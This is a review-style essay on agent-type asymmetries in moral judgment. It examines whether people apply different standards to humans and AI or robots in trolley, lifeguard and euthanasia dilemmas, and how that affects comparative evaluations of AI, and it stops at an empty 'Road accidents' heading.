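# Different moral standards for humans and AI, and what they do to comparisons of the two

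## How people's moral judgments of humans and AI are compared

People often make different moral judgments of the same act depending on whether a human or a machine did it, a difference called an *agent-type asymmetry*. They judge machines more harshly in some cases and more leniently in others. In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the experiments, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) report that people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash, but feel less outrage when a machine discriminates than when a person does. These asymmetries matter outside psychology because researchers now ask people to rate the moral answers and conduct of AI systems, often alongside those of humans. If raters apply different standards to people and machines, their scores will reflect the standards as well as the conduct.

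In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked American adults about a train that has lost its brakes and steering and is heading for a wall with four miners aboard. An agent at a switch can divert the train onto a side rail, which will save the four but kill one miner working there. The agent was a repairman in one version and an advanced repair robot in another, and in each version 71.1% said diverting the train was permissible. These equal percentages don't show that people judged the two agents in the same way. One rater may be picturing a frightened man with seconds to decide, and another a device that carries out what its makers built into it. The comparison also depends a good deal on which moral question the raters had to answer.

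### Kinds of moral judgment

Psychologists have used the phrase "moral judgment" for many different measures, including how bad an act is, whether it is forbidden, whether someone should do it, and how much blame the person deserves. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, sorted these by what people are judging and what information they draw on. The simplest kind is an evaluation, a sense of good or bad that arises within about half a second and can attach to almost anything, including a broken leg or a poor joke. Experiments about machines mostly use the other kinds, which need more thought.

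A *norm judgment* concerns what an agent may or should do. People make it before the act, about something the agent can choose whether to do, and they use it to advise, warn and teach. Someone who answers "Is it permissible for the repairman to throw the switch?" makes a norm judgment. People make a *wrongness judgment* after the act, about whether it broke a moral norm. They judge almost only intentional acts this way, and they consider why the agent acted. In Malle's example, a father who hurts his daughter acts wrongly unless he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot.

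A *blame judgment* is a judgment of how much fault an agent bears. It draws on more information than the other moral judgments: whether the agent caused the harm, whether the agent meant to, for what reasons, and whether the agent could and should have prevented it. Blame judgments also cover accidents, which judgments of wrongness mostly do not. English usage reflects this difference. People readily ask how much blame someone deserves for what happened, but Malle found no instances of "how wrong was what happened" or similar phrases in a billion-word corpus.

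One person can therefore call an act permissible and still blame the agent. Suppose the repairman had skipped the brake inspection that morning. A rater can think he was allowed to throw the switch once the train was loose, and still blame him for the death because he could have prevented it by doing the inspection. Or suppose he had long hated the man on the side rail and was glad of the excuse to kill him. Diverting the train would be just as permissible, but a rater could blame him for his motive.

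Ordinary raters may not separate these judgments as clearly as the definitions do. Malle describes a 2015 experiment in which 65% of one group said that switching was permissible in a dilemma like the miners'. A second group learned that the agent had switched, and 49% of them called it wrong, compared with the roughly 35% expected if "wrong" simply meant "not permissible". But other researchers obtained nearly the same ratings whether they asked how wrong, how forbidden or how blameworthy a violation was. Malle suspects that this was because those studies asked every question about a finished act and on a rating scale, which led raters to read "permissible" as "not wrong". He may be right, but he offers this as a conjecture and calls for a proper comparison.

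People can answer even two norm questions differently. Chen and Xie asked each of their 1,002 participants both whether diverting the train was permissible and whether the agent should do it. Of the 333 who said it was impermissible, 89 said the agent should do it. Those answers are logically inconsistent, but perhaps these people saw both options as forbidden and picked the less terrible one. Researchers who report "moral approval" of a robot therefore need to state which question they asked.

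Malle notes that researchers study positive moral judgments, such as praise, much less often than negative ones, and he leaves them out of his scheme. This gap is awkward for AI evaluation, where raters are often asked which of two answers is better or which author is more virtuous. Judging virtue adds a further step, because raters must infer an author's character from what the author did rather than judge the act itself.

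All of these judgments were designed for people and carry assumptions about them. Saying what an agent "should" do presupposes that it can choose, and blaming it presupposes that it could have foreseen and prevented the harm. A rater who judges a robot has to decide whether these assumptions hold, or answer as if they did. Most raters seem willing to answer, though this doesn't settle what their answers mean. Bonnefon and colleagues find that people direct anger and blame at machines much as they do at humans.

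### Dilemmas and matched vignettes

The miners' case is a *sacrificial dilemma*, in which harming one person would save several others. Researchers like such cases because two broad families of moral theory conflict over them. In consequentialist theories, of which utilitarianism is the best known, whether an act is right depends on its results. In deontological theories, it depends on whether the act conforms to duties, rules or rights that bind whatever the results. The *utilitarian choice* is the option with the best total outcome, here throwing the switch. The *deontological choice* is the option that respects the rule or duty, here leaving the switch alone because of the rule against killing.

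These labels describe the options, not people's reasons for choosing them. Someone who would leave the switch alone may hold a principle against killing, dislike interfering, or doubt the story's assurance that the four will certainly die. Judgments also depend on whether saving the four requires the victim's death. On the side rail, the miner's death is a side effect that the agent foresees but does not need. In other versions, the agent can save the four only by using the victim as an instrument, for example by putting a body in the train's path. Many people who accept the first sacrifice reject the second.

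Experimenters test whether the agent makes a difference with a *matched vignette*, a short story that different raters read in identical words except for who acts. They assign each rater a version at random. With enough raters, this makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, fondness for technology and everything else, so any difference between their answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the change of agent. Chen and Xie coded each "permissible" as 1 and each "impermissible" as 0, so the difference between two group averages estimates the effect of swapping one agent for another. Hidalgo, in *How Humans Judge Machines*, used the same design on a larger scale, with 5,904 people split at random between a machine group and a human group, and with scenarios that went well beyond trolley problems.

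This is a *between-rater* comparison, since no one sees both versions, and its weakness is noise. Chen and Xie used four versions of the story, with about 250 people reading each. With groups of that size, a gap has to reach roughly eight percentage points to be statistically significant by the usual test. When asked what the agent should do, 78.7% wanted the robot to divert the train and 73.1% wanted the repairman to. That 5.6-point gap is not significant, but this doesn't show that people want the same from both.

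In a *within-rater* comparison, each person judges both the human and the machine. Differences between raters then cancel out, so a smaller sample is enough. But raters can see what the experiment is about, and someone who has just excused the human may excuse the machine to be consistent, or may deliberately treat it differently. Within-rater studies therefore measure the difference that people are prepared to defend, whereas between-rater studies can detect one they may not know they make.

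Neither design guarantees that raters imagine the same scene. Readers of matched vignettes can still fill in different details, depending on what "robot" brings to mind, and even small additions affect their judgments. When Chen and Xie told some participants that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, the share who found its act permissible was about nine percentage points lower.

### From paired conduct to scores for AI

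An evaluation of a real AI system usually has less control than this, because the system and the human write their own answers, so the content varies along with the source. The usual remedy is to ask a judge to compare the two answers side by side. This format goes back to a proposal by Allen, Varner and Zinser in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000).

The Moral Turing Test is based on Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing wanted to avoid arguing over what thinking is. Stahl explains in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* that the Moral Turing Test similarly avoids arguing over what morality requires, since philosophers disagree about it. The judge talks with both parties about moral matters, and the machine counts as a moral agent if the judge cannot identify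 it more often than by chance.

Allen, Varner and Zinser recognized that talking about morality is different from acting morally, so they proposed a second version of the test. The judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant things that a human and a machine have actually done, with every clue to the agent's identity removed. But a machine that consistently behaved better than people would be easy to identify, and would therefore fail. To avoid this problem, they proposed the *comparative Moral Turing Test*, in which the judge says which of the two agents is less moral. The machine passes if judges do not pick it more often than the human.

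Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that all of these tests examine the wrong thing. A person can be good at saying that helping others is right and never help anyone, and reading a description of an act doesn't show whether an agent performs it. This objection seems correct for the conversational version but is weaker for the later versions, which call for records of real actions. A narrower worry about those versions is that the descriptions leave things out. Judging blame requires knowing an agent's reasons and circumstances, and someone has to decide how much of these to write down for each agent.

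Removing the clues to identity also prevents judges from knowingly applying a special standard to the machine, an effect the original proposal did not dwell on. Current evaluations differ in whether they remove these clues, and they use human judgment in four main ways.

In a *blind rating*, the rater judges an answer or act without a *source label*, a statement of who produced it. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why some act was or was not wrong. Students had written one passage in each pair, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had written the other. The participants answered questions such as which responder was more virtuous, and on most questions they favored GPT-4. Raters who see no label still have a *source belief*, their own idea of who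 produced the answer, and Aharoni and colleagues expected most of their participants to assume a human author. If the participants did assume that, they judged GPT-4's passages by the standard they apply to people.

In a *labelled rating*, the rater is told who produced the answer, though the label may be false. An experimenter can label the same text "written by an AI" for some raters and "written by a person" for others, which makes it a matched vignette. If the labels are true and the texts differ, a preference for one side could come from the words, the label or both.

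In the third method, researchers collect human answers to moral questions in advance and score a model by how closely it agrees with them, so nobody rates the model directly. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of a paper critical of this practice describes proposals to use about 500,000 survey responses to trolley-style problems this way. Under these proposals, if people strongly prefer to spare more lives, the "right" choice for the algorithm is the one that matches their preference. Because this method treats popular opinion as the correct answer, it is important to know which agent the people surveyed had in mind. They may want different things from a human driver than from a self-driving car.

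Human ratings are also used to train the models. After a language model has learned to predict text from a very large collection, developers adapt it further. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage as typically using examples that people have annotated or people's feedback on the quality of the model's outputs. If those raters want something from a machine that they would not want from a person, the training will push the model toward it. If similar raters later evaluate the finished model, their standard will have affected both its training and its evaluation.

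### Validity

Testing specialists distinguish between *reliability* and *validity*. A measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results across occasions and raters. Its validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it, so the same score can be more valid for one use than for another. For example, a scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable, and it will show whether someone has gained weight even though it gives the wrong figure for what they weigh.

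Comparing two groups also requires *measurement invariance*, which holds when equal scores mean the same thing for both. Ye and colleagues point out that this can fail at a basic level when the groups are humans and language models, because a construct such as "values" may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. The raters can also cause it to fail in a *comparative evaluation*, a test that scores AI and human moral answers or acts against each other. Even if the repairman and the robot do exactly the same thing, raters may mean something different by "4 out of 7" for each.

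Matched vignettes can show whether people hold humans and machines to different standards, but no experiment on raters can show by itself whether someone has misread a score because of that difference, since that depends on what the score is for. Suppose the repairman and the robot both freeze and let the four miners die, and raters give the man 3 out of 7 for blame and the robot 5. A mining company that wants to know how the public would react to its robot can use the 5 as it is. An engineer who concludes from the two scores that the robot behaved worse is mistaken, because both did the same thing.

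## What people expect of robots in life-and-death dilemmas, and whom they blame

The dilemma of the four miners comes from the first experiments to compare people's moral judgments of a human and a robot, which Bertram Malle and colleagues published in 2015. They concluded that people expect a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blame it more when it refuses. Chen and Xie still cite the study for the view that people expect more utilitarian choices from AI than from humans. Later experiments, many by Malle's group, support only part of the 2015 conclusion.

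### The original result

In the first experiment, 157 people considered a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" at the switch and said whether it was permissible for the agent to divert the train. They then learned what the agent had decided and rated how much blame it deserved on a slider from none to the most possible. In the second experiment, 159 people said whether the decision was morally wrong.

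| | Repairman | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Called diverting the train permissible (first experiment) | 65% | 78% |
| Average blame for diverting it (first experiment) | 47.7 | 41.5 |
| Average blame for not diverting it (first experiment) | 24.7 | 34.3 |
| Called diverting it wrong (second experiment) | 49% | 13% |
| Called not diverting it wrong (second experiment) | 15% | 30% |

The 13-point gap in permissibility had a p-value of .08, meaning that if people made no distinction between the two agents, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance in about one experiment in twelve. The blame ratings differed more in pattern than in overall level. People gave the repairman nearly twice as much blame for acting as for doing nothing, while the robot's two ratings were only seven points apart. Most strikingly, nearly half of the participants called the repairman's sacrifice wrong, and about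 one in eight called the robot's wrong.

Each of the three differences needs its own test. If people think a robot ought to divert the train, that could explain both why they don't call it wrong for doing so and why they blame it for failing to. But people could also blame the robot more for inaction without expecting anything different from it, because someone can hold the repairman and the robot to exactly the same norm and still find it easier to excuse the repairman for breaking it.

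### Expectations

In the 2015 data, when participants judged both agents, the permissibility gap depended on which one they judged first. When the human came first, 65% said he could divert the train and 83% said the robot could. When the robot came first, the gap nearly vanished. Perhaps people who have just allowed a robot to do something feel inconsistent if they forbid a man to do it, whereas people who start with the man don't mind allowing the robot a little more. Whatever the cause, it's hard to call the gap a settled expectation when changing the order of the questions nearly removes it.

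The gap also shrank when *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reanalyzed the first experiment, with 73.5% for the robot and 65.4% for the human (p = .36). These figures cover 127 people instead of 157. The human percentage barely changed, so the missing thirty had probably read about the robot and refused to treat it as a moral agent, since these researchers usually exclude such participants. If so, part of the original gap may have come from people who found it permissible for the robot to divert the train because they didn't think moral rules applied to it.

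Larger American replications then found no gap. Komatsu and colleagues mention a series of studies, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which people applied indistinguishable norms to humans and robots. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) similarly describes this line of research as showing generally similar norms and, under some conditions, different blame. Chen and Xie also found matching percentages for the repairman and the robot.

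In 2025, Malle and colleagues revised their 2015 claim that people expect robots to be more utilitarian than humans. In thirteen studies reported in *Cognition*, they found similar norms for the two agents but less blame for humans who do nothing. In the miners' case, most people think that either agent may divert the train, but they blame a human less than a robot for failing to do it. The original claim rested on this difference in blame and a shaky difference in permissibility, not on a difference in what people want the agents to do.

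Japan may be an exception to this. Earlier cross-national research found the Japanese somewhat more reluctant than Americans to sacrifice one person for several, and linked this to low "relational mobility", meaning that people tend to keep the same relationships throughout their lives. Komatsu and colleagues reasoned that relational mobility would hardly apply to a robot. They therefore predicted that Japanese participants would object more to a human sacrificing one person than to a robot doing so, while Americans would treat the two alike.

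In their first experiment, on about 500 users of a Japanese crowdsourcing site, 64.7% called it permissible for the robot to divert the train and 54.8% called it permissible for the human. The gap was statistically significant but hardly larger than the eight-point gap in the reanalyzed American data, so it did not show that the two countries differed. Their second experiment ran in both countries at once and used a more graphic story, in which a robot or a human can stop the train by opening a chute. This drops a heavy load onto the track but also makes a worker fall to his death. Among the Japanese participants, 50.6% called this permissible for the robot and 39.7% for the human. The American figures were 54.8% for the robot and 56.8% for the human.

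This is reasonable evidence for a cultural difference, but the two samples also differed in other ways. The Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21 who took part as coursework, while the Americans were paid online workers with an average age of 37. Age or education could therefore explain some of the apparent cultural difference. The Japanese participants also attributed more trust, intelligence and feeling to robots, but none of these measures predicted the difference in norms.

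People may also expect different things of humans and robots when saving the others requires using the victim as a means. Chen and Xie report that Chu and Liu (2023) studied such cases and found that more participants thought a robot should sacrifice the victim than thought a human should. This is the best remaining evidence that people want robots to be more utilitarian than humans.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, found that whether the agent was a human or an AI made no overall difference to how permissible people judged its choices. They gave 194 undergraduates the footbridge dilemma, in which the agent can save five people only by pushing someone into the path of a trolley. The agent was either a railway worker or an "artificial intelligence program". On a 100-point permissibility scale, participants rated pushing at 38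 and holding back at 63. The agent may have mattered more for one choice than for the other, but this result was not statistically significant (p = .068).

These two results don't directly contradict each other. Chu and Liu's finding concerns what the agent should do, whereas the undergraduates rated an act that the agent had already performed or declined to perform. They also used a rating scale, and Malle suspects that this format leads people to read "permissible" as "not wrong". A disembodied program pushing a man off a bridge is also harder to picture than a robot doing it. In 2015, Hristova and Grinberg's *Should Robots Kill?* compared a human, a humanoid and an automated system in both types of dilemma, but Komatsu and colleagues consider its sample too small for a firm comparison. The difference in means cases is plausible but still needs a large replication that asks what the agent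 should do.

### Wrongness

The wrongness result was the largest in 2015 but has replicated least well. A year later, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz reported three online experiments based on the miners' story, with almost 2,000 participants in total. None of the three reproduced the result. In the last one, 18% of participants said it was wrong for a mechanical-looking robot to intervene, and 25% said it was wrong for a human. For doing nothing, the figures were 24% for the robot and 20% for the human. These differences run in the same direction as the original ones but are far smaller, and chance could easily produce them (p = .31). The researchers added that other recent studies in their laboratory had usually found little or no effect on wrongness.

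Another result from their first experiment suggests that these judgments are unstable. Some participants saw one drawing of the agent beside the text, and others saw five drawings that illustrated the story step by step. With one drawing, 14% thought the robot had acted wrongly and 27% thought the human had. With five, more participants faulted the robot (27%) than the human (20%). Nobody had predicted this reversal, and no theory of how people see machines obviously explains it.

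Malle and Scheutz point out that people hesitate to call either choice wrong, because the dilemma supplies good reasons for both. When only a fifth or a quarter of participants call any choice wrong, a yes-or-no question leaves little room for a difference to appear. The failures to find a difference are therefore less informative than they look, but the question format can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues used a 100-point scale and still found no effect of the agent on wrongness in either the trolley or the footbridge dilemma. According to PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, their third experiment, which combined the two dilemmas, found no effect either.

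### Blame

Studies repeatedly find differences in blame, but the size and pattern of those differences vary with how the researchers present the agent and the story. The 2016 experiments tried to find out what sort of robot people have in mind. Participants read about a human, a robot or an AI, with a drawing of the agent beside the text. The robot looked mechanical in one version and humanoid in the other, but the text described both in the same words.

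In the first of these experiments, participants blamed the mechanical robot more for doing nothing (31.4) than for diverting the train (24.0). They blamed the human much more for diverting it (47.9) than for doing nothing (27.8). They also blamed the humanoid robot and the AI more for diverting the train than for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that a human-like appearance leads people to judge a robot much as they would a person.

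The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The second experiment, the largest with 941 participants, did not replicate the first: people blamed every agent, including the mechanical robot, more for acting than for not acting. The third came closer to replicating it, but the difference between the human and the pictured mechanical robot was not significant (p = .08). In the first experiment, the mechanical robot differed significantly from the human and the humanoid robot did not, but the direct comparison between the two robots was not significant (p = .11), so the experiment does not establish that they differed from each other.

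*Moral Uncanny Valley* (Laakasuo, 2021) reports two later experiments on identical moral choices made by humans and by robots of varying strangeness. According to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception*, people considered decisions by humanoid robots less ethically sound than the same decisions by a human or a traditional-looking robot. In the earlier studies, by contrast, a human-like appearance brought judgments of the robot closer to judgments of a human. Those studies measured blame, while the later experiments measured the moral quality of the decision. Still, nobody can yet predict from a robot's looks how people will judge it.

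Wording also matters. In half of the 2016 stories, the agent decided whether to "switch the train onto the side rail", and in the other half, whether to "direct the train toward the single miner". In the first experiment, people spread their blame differently for the human and the mechanical robot when the phrase was neutral, but in the same way when it drew attention to the victim.

The researchers usually call their result an "asymmetry", meaning that the difference between blame for acting and blame for not acting is larger for one agent than for the other. People might blame a robot less than a human for intervening, or blame it more for not intervening. The table separates these two possibilities. Each figure is the robot's average blame minus the human's, in points out of 100. The rows for Malle and Scheutz cover neutral wording and, where there was a picture, the mechanical robot.

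| Experiment | Intervening | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, first experiment | −6.2 | +9.6 |
| Malle and Scheutz, first experiment | −23.9 | +3.6 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third experiment, text only | −26.6 | +4.1 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third experiment, with picture | −16.3 | +6.5 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan, switch | −2.0 | +8.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan and US, chute | +1.2 | +9.4 |

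In every row, people blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing, by roughly four to ten points. Blame for intervening ranged from much lower for the robot to no different. In 2016, most of the asymmetry came from leniency toward a robot that sacrificed someone. In the 2021 experiments, people no longer blamed the robot less for intervening, but they still blamed it more for inaction.

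Much of this shift probably comes from how the researchers handled participants who would not blame a machine. In the first 2016 experiment, 35.5% refused to blame the artificial agents. People who do this typically say that a robot has no moral compass or conscious thought, or that it only follows its programming, so the people who created the program are to blame. Malle and Scheutz noticed that such participants often set the slider to zero, which lowers the robot's average blame whatever it decided. The 2016 averages in the table include these participants. Komatsu and colleagues excluded them, which removed 16% to 25% of those who read about a robot.

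Both approaches have drawbacks. If researchers keep these people in, some of the zeros come from people who think the question makes no sense, not from people who think the robot did nothing blameworthy. If researchers leave them out, they remove people only from the robot group, since nobody objects that a repairman lacks a moral compass. Random assignment then no longer guarantees that the two groups are alike, and the people who remain in the robot group may be more inclined to blame in general. In the second 2016 experiment, participants also rejected the question more often when the agent had done nothing, so leaving them out could also distort the comparison between the two decisions. The robot gets more blame for inaction under either approach, which is reassuring.

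The chute experiment provides weaker evidence for Americans. When the agent did nothing, the difference between the ratings of the robot and the human was significant for the two countries combined but not for the Americans alone. Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference by the typical spread of the ratings, was .42 in Japan and .24 in the United States. Komatsu and colleagues point to the smaller American sample, and to two earlier American data sets that used the same story, in which *d* was about .42 or .43.

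The researchers also looked separately at participants who had said it was permissible to open the chute and then learned that the agent had not opened it. In this subgroup, the robot received just under 17 points more blame than the human, with similar results in both countries. Everyone in the subgroup had given the same answer to the norm question, so a difference in that answer can't explain the difference in blame. But the researchers go too far when they say these participants saw inaction as a violation of a norm, because someone can think an agent *may* sacrifice a worker without thinking that it *must*.

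#### Drone strikes

In 2019, Malle and colleagues published studies that used a military dilemma instead of one set in a mine. A human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent must either launch a strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but could kill a child, or cancel it to protect the child and risk the attack. The researchers found that people applied the same norms to the human and the machines but again blamed them differently. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, which reviews the result, reports that participants blamed the human pilot far more for canceling the strike than for launching it, but blamed the artificial agents about equally for either decision.

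This supports separating norms from blame, but it complicates the idea that people simply forgive humans who hold back. The pilot who held back got more blame than the pilot who fired, the opposite of what happened to the repairman. In both settings, the choice made a large difference to how much people blamed the human and a smaller difference to how much they blamed the machine. In 2015, the repairman's two blame ratings were 23 points apart and the robot's were seven points apart. Perhaps people excuse whichever decision they find understandable for someone in that position, which may be freezing for a repairman and carrying out the strike for a pilot.

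#### More blame whatever the machine does

Zhang and colleagues found a simpler pattern in their first experiment, in which 195 undergraduates judged a railway worker or an AI program in the standard trolley dilemma. Participants blamed the AI more than the worker (44.0 against 31.6) and rated its behavior as less moral (53.1 against 61.7). Whether the agent had diverted the trolley made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that people dislike AI making moral decisions at all, whatever it decides.

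They describe their third experiment as consistent with the first two, but the details only partly match. According to PsyPost, participants again blamed the AI more than the human in the trolley dilemma. They also judged the AI's behavior less permissible, a difference not found before, but the earlier difference in how moral the behavior seemed did not recur. Blame was the only one of the four ratings that differed between human and AI both times in the trolley dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, neither permissibility nor blame depended on whether the agent was human or AI.

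Zhang's participants blamed an agent that diverted the trolley more if it was an AI, which conflicts with the 2015 line of research. None of the experiments in the table found more than a trivial difference in that direction. The agent's description might explain the conflict. Zhang's agent was a program, and in the 2016 experiments people blamed "an AI" in a different pattern from a mechanical robot, though the pattern for the AI resembled the one for a human. The participants and the series of questions they answered also differed. No one seems to have run the two versions side by side, so this explanation remains a guess. Both lines of research found that people blame a machine more than a human when it stands by and lets the larger group die.

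Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied interactions between humans and autonomous machines. People blamed agents who violated a norm more than agents who conformed to one, and the difference was similar for humans and machines. They conclude that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans when they see the machines as acting autonomously. Sacrificial dilemmas may be unusual because someone dies and the agent breaks some rule whatever it does, which leaves a lot of room for excuses. When it is clear which agent broke a norm and which kept it, there is less room for excuses, and the human may have less of an advantage over the machine.

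Of the three differences that Malle and colleagues reported in 2015, only the difference in blame has replicated, and mainly for agents who do nothing. The difference in wrongness has not convincingly reappeared. The difference in expectations seems to be absent from the ordinary switch case in the United States, though questions remain about Japan and about sacrifices that use the victim as a means. The difference in blame is modest. In the chute experiment, *d* for inaction was .36 over both countries, which means that a randomly chosen person who judged the robot would give more blame than a randomly chosen person who judged the human about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

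## How the difference changes with the setting, the act and the question asked

The miners' dilemma gives people two reasons to blame a robot that leaves the switch alone: it failed to save the larger number, and it did nothing while people died. The dilemma can't separate these reasons, because the utilitarian choice is also the only one that requires action. Someone who doesn't think the numbers matter may still think a repair robot that does nothing has failed at its job. Testing whether people hold robots to a utilitarian standard therefore requires a dilemma in which both choices are actions.

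### Rescues in which the agent must act

*Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) uses such a dilemma. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three end up in cold water. The fisherman drifts away from the other two, and a lifeguard has time to reach him or them, but not both. Rescuing the motorboaters would save two lives instead of one, but they caused the accident. The lifeguard is a human in one version and a robot in the other. The researchers ran seven experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, and a public survey on the website of Finland's national broadcaster.

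In the first experiment, 216 Finnish-speaking adults rated their approval of the lifeguard's decision on a seven-point scale. They approved of the robot about one point more when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the two motorboaters. For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.3 points and not significant. The robot result is the opposite of what we would expect if people simply wanted robots to save as many lives as possible.

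About 19,000 people answered the public survey, which covered only a robot lifeguard. They rated the acceptability of saving the one innocent fisherman at 6.3 out of 7 and of saving the two drunk motorboaters at 2.9. When a motor failure caused the crash, so that nobody was at fault, the ratings were 4.9 for the fisherman and 5.1 for the motorboaters. Respondents cared a great deal about guilt and very little about saving two people instead of one. The survey included no human lifeguard for comparison, so it can't show whether respondents would want a person to act differently.

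The evidence for a double standard in this choice is weaker than the first experiment suggests. Two follow-ups, with 186 and 266 participants, varied whether the robot was an android or a floating drone and whether it could think for itself. Both again found that the effect of the decision depended on the type of lifeguard, but in all three experiments this result was only just significant, with a p-value of about .04. The researchers then ran three larger experiments with an android. In two of them, one with 912 English speakers and one with 811 Czech speakers, either the fisherman or the motorboaters were drunk. In the third, with 915 English speakers, the two parties were equally at fault or equally innocent. The table shows each choice's acceptability rating when the android made it minus its rating when the human made it, on a seven-point scale.

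| Whom the lifeguard saves | Who is left in the water | Android minus human |
|---|---|---|
| A drunk fisherman | Two sober motorboaters | −0.69 (English speakers), −0.76 (Czech speakers) |
| Two drunk motorboaters | A sober fisherman | −0.06 (English speakers), −0.40 (Czech speakers) |
| The fisherman, with fault equal | Two motorboaters | −0.49 |
| Two motorboaters, with fault equal | The fisherman | −0.05 |

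The English speakers did not object more to the android than to the human for saving the two drunk motorboaters. The Czech speakers did, but only about half as strongly as when it saved the drunk fisherman. The result is firmer for a lifeguard who saves one drunk man while two sober people drown, a choice that is hard to defend by either numbers or guilt. When fault was equal, people marked the android down for saving one person instead of two. So some of the stricter demand on robots to save the larger number remains even when doing nothing is not an option, but it gives way when the larger group is to blame for the accident.

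Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people judge a robot's bad decision more harshly than a human's, but judge good decisions by the two about equally. Their combined figures, given as Hedges' *g* (similar to Cohen's *d*), support this. People approved of the robot slightly less than the human for saving the guilty party (*g* = −0.29), while the difference for saving the innocent party (*g* = −0.06) could easily be due to chance.

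One experiment doesn't fit this conclusion. It put one drunk motorboater in the water with the fisherman, so that the numbers were equal and only guilt differed. The 446 participants strongly preferred that the lifeguard save the fisherman, but they judged human and robot lifeguards alike. The researchers suggest that people may judge different agents more uniformly when the right answer is obvious. Yet it is at least as obvious that a lifeguard shouldn't save one drunk man over two sober people, and the gap between judgments of the human and the robots was largest in that case.

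The conclusion is also hard to use for prediction, because you have to know in advance which decision people will consider bad. For the experiment with equal fault, the researchers expected people to object most to an android that saved a drunk fisherman over two drunk motorboaters, but participants objected more when everyone was innocent.

### Decisions about patients

Findings on medical decisions fit less well with the idea that machines lose approval only for bad choices. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reported eight experiments with 5,837 participants. Most of the experiments used the story of Andy, who has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and depends on a ventilator. A human doctor or a robot doctor reviews his case, concludes that he will most likely never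 wake up, and either turns off the ventilator or leaves it on.

When the doctor turned the ventilator off, 628 English speakers approved of the robot 0.76 points less than the human on a seven-point scale, and 301 Czech speakers approved of it 0.52 points less. When the doctor left it on, neither group clearly distinguished between the robot and the human. But both groups generally preferred turning the ventilator off, so the robot lost approval for the better option. The rule could be saved by calling this the worse option when a robot does it, but that would use the result to define which option is worse.

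The difference remained when a human was kept in the process. In three further experiments, one agent recommended turning off the ventilator and another made the final decision. People approved of the decision less when both agents were artificial than when both were human, by 0.81 points among 285 Finnish speakers and by 1.04 and 0.63 points in two English-speaking samples of 401 and 1,154. In the first two experiments, approval was also lower when an AI only advised a human doctor. In the third, people also judged the decision to leave the ventilator on, and their approval did not depend on whether a human or an AI had recommended it or carried it out.

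Asking about fault may give different results for such teams. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* (Giroux, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people found less fault with humans who had decided jointly with an AI than with humans who had decided alone. In the joint decisions, they also found less fault with the AI than with the human. People might therefore dislike a decision more because an AI took part in it, and still hold each party less responsible.

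#### When the patient asks to die

Laakasuo and colleagues also studied a conscious, terminally ill man who can't breathe properly and repeatedly asks to die. In different versions, a human or robot doctor never starts the respirator, removes it, gives him a risky pain treatment that kills him, or sedates him so deeply that he dies. The researchers write in their abstract that the gap in approval between human and robot disappeared in active euthanasia, and give a lethal injection and the removal of a respirator as examples. Their results support this only for removing the respirator, where the robot received 0.29 points less approval than the human, a difference that was not significant. For the other three acts, including the fatal sedation, the gap was at least 0.44 points and significant.

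Even the exception for the respirator is doubtful. Its gap of 0.29 points was not much smaller than the average of 0.43 across the four acts, and the overall test did not show that the gap differed between acts. A patient's request may make people more willing to accept a robot's decision, but this experiment, with 830 participants, doesn't show that it makes them judge robots and humans alike.

The request seems to matter more when the patient is refusing treatment. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a nurse had to decide whether to forcibly medicate an unwilling patient. People approved less of a robot nurse than a human nurse when the nurse used force, but at least as much when the nurse declined to. They approved most when a robot refused a superior AI's order to medicate the patient. So people can approve of machines as much as humans, or more, at least when the machines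 respect a person's wishes.

#### When the doctor is competent

A further experiment, with 1,089 participants, used Andy's case again and described the doctor either as precise and admired by colleagues or as constantly making mistakes. When both doctors were competent, the approval gap for turning off the ventilator shrank to 0.15 points, which was not significant. But people now approved of the robot 0.47 points less than the human for leaving the ventilator on, a decision that had shown no gap before.

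The final experiment had only robot doctors. Its 1,097 participants approved of turning off the ventilator slightly more, by 0.21 points, when the robot used a method it could explain. Without a human doctor for comparison, the experiment can't show how much of the gap in approval between human and robot doctors comes from a lack of explanation.

Laakasuo and colleagues preregistered all eight experiments, but none of their hypotheses held consistently, and they ask readers to treat the work as exploratory. People approved less of robots that withdraw life support from a comatose patient than of humans who do the same. This finding is fairly secure because it appeared in several samples and three languages. The evidence for each condition under which the difference disappears comes from only one or two experiments.

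### Road accidents

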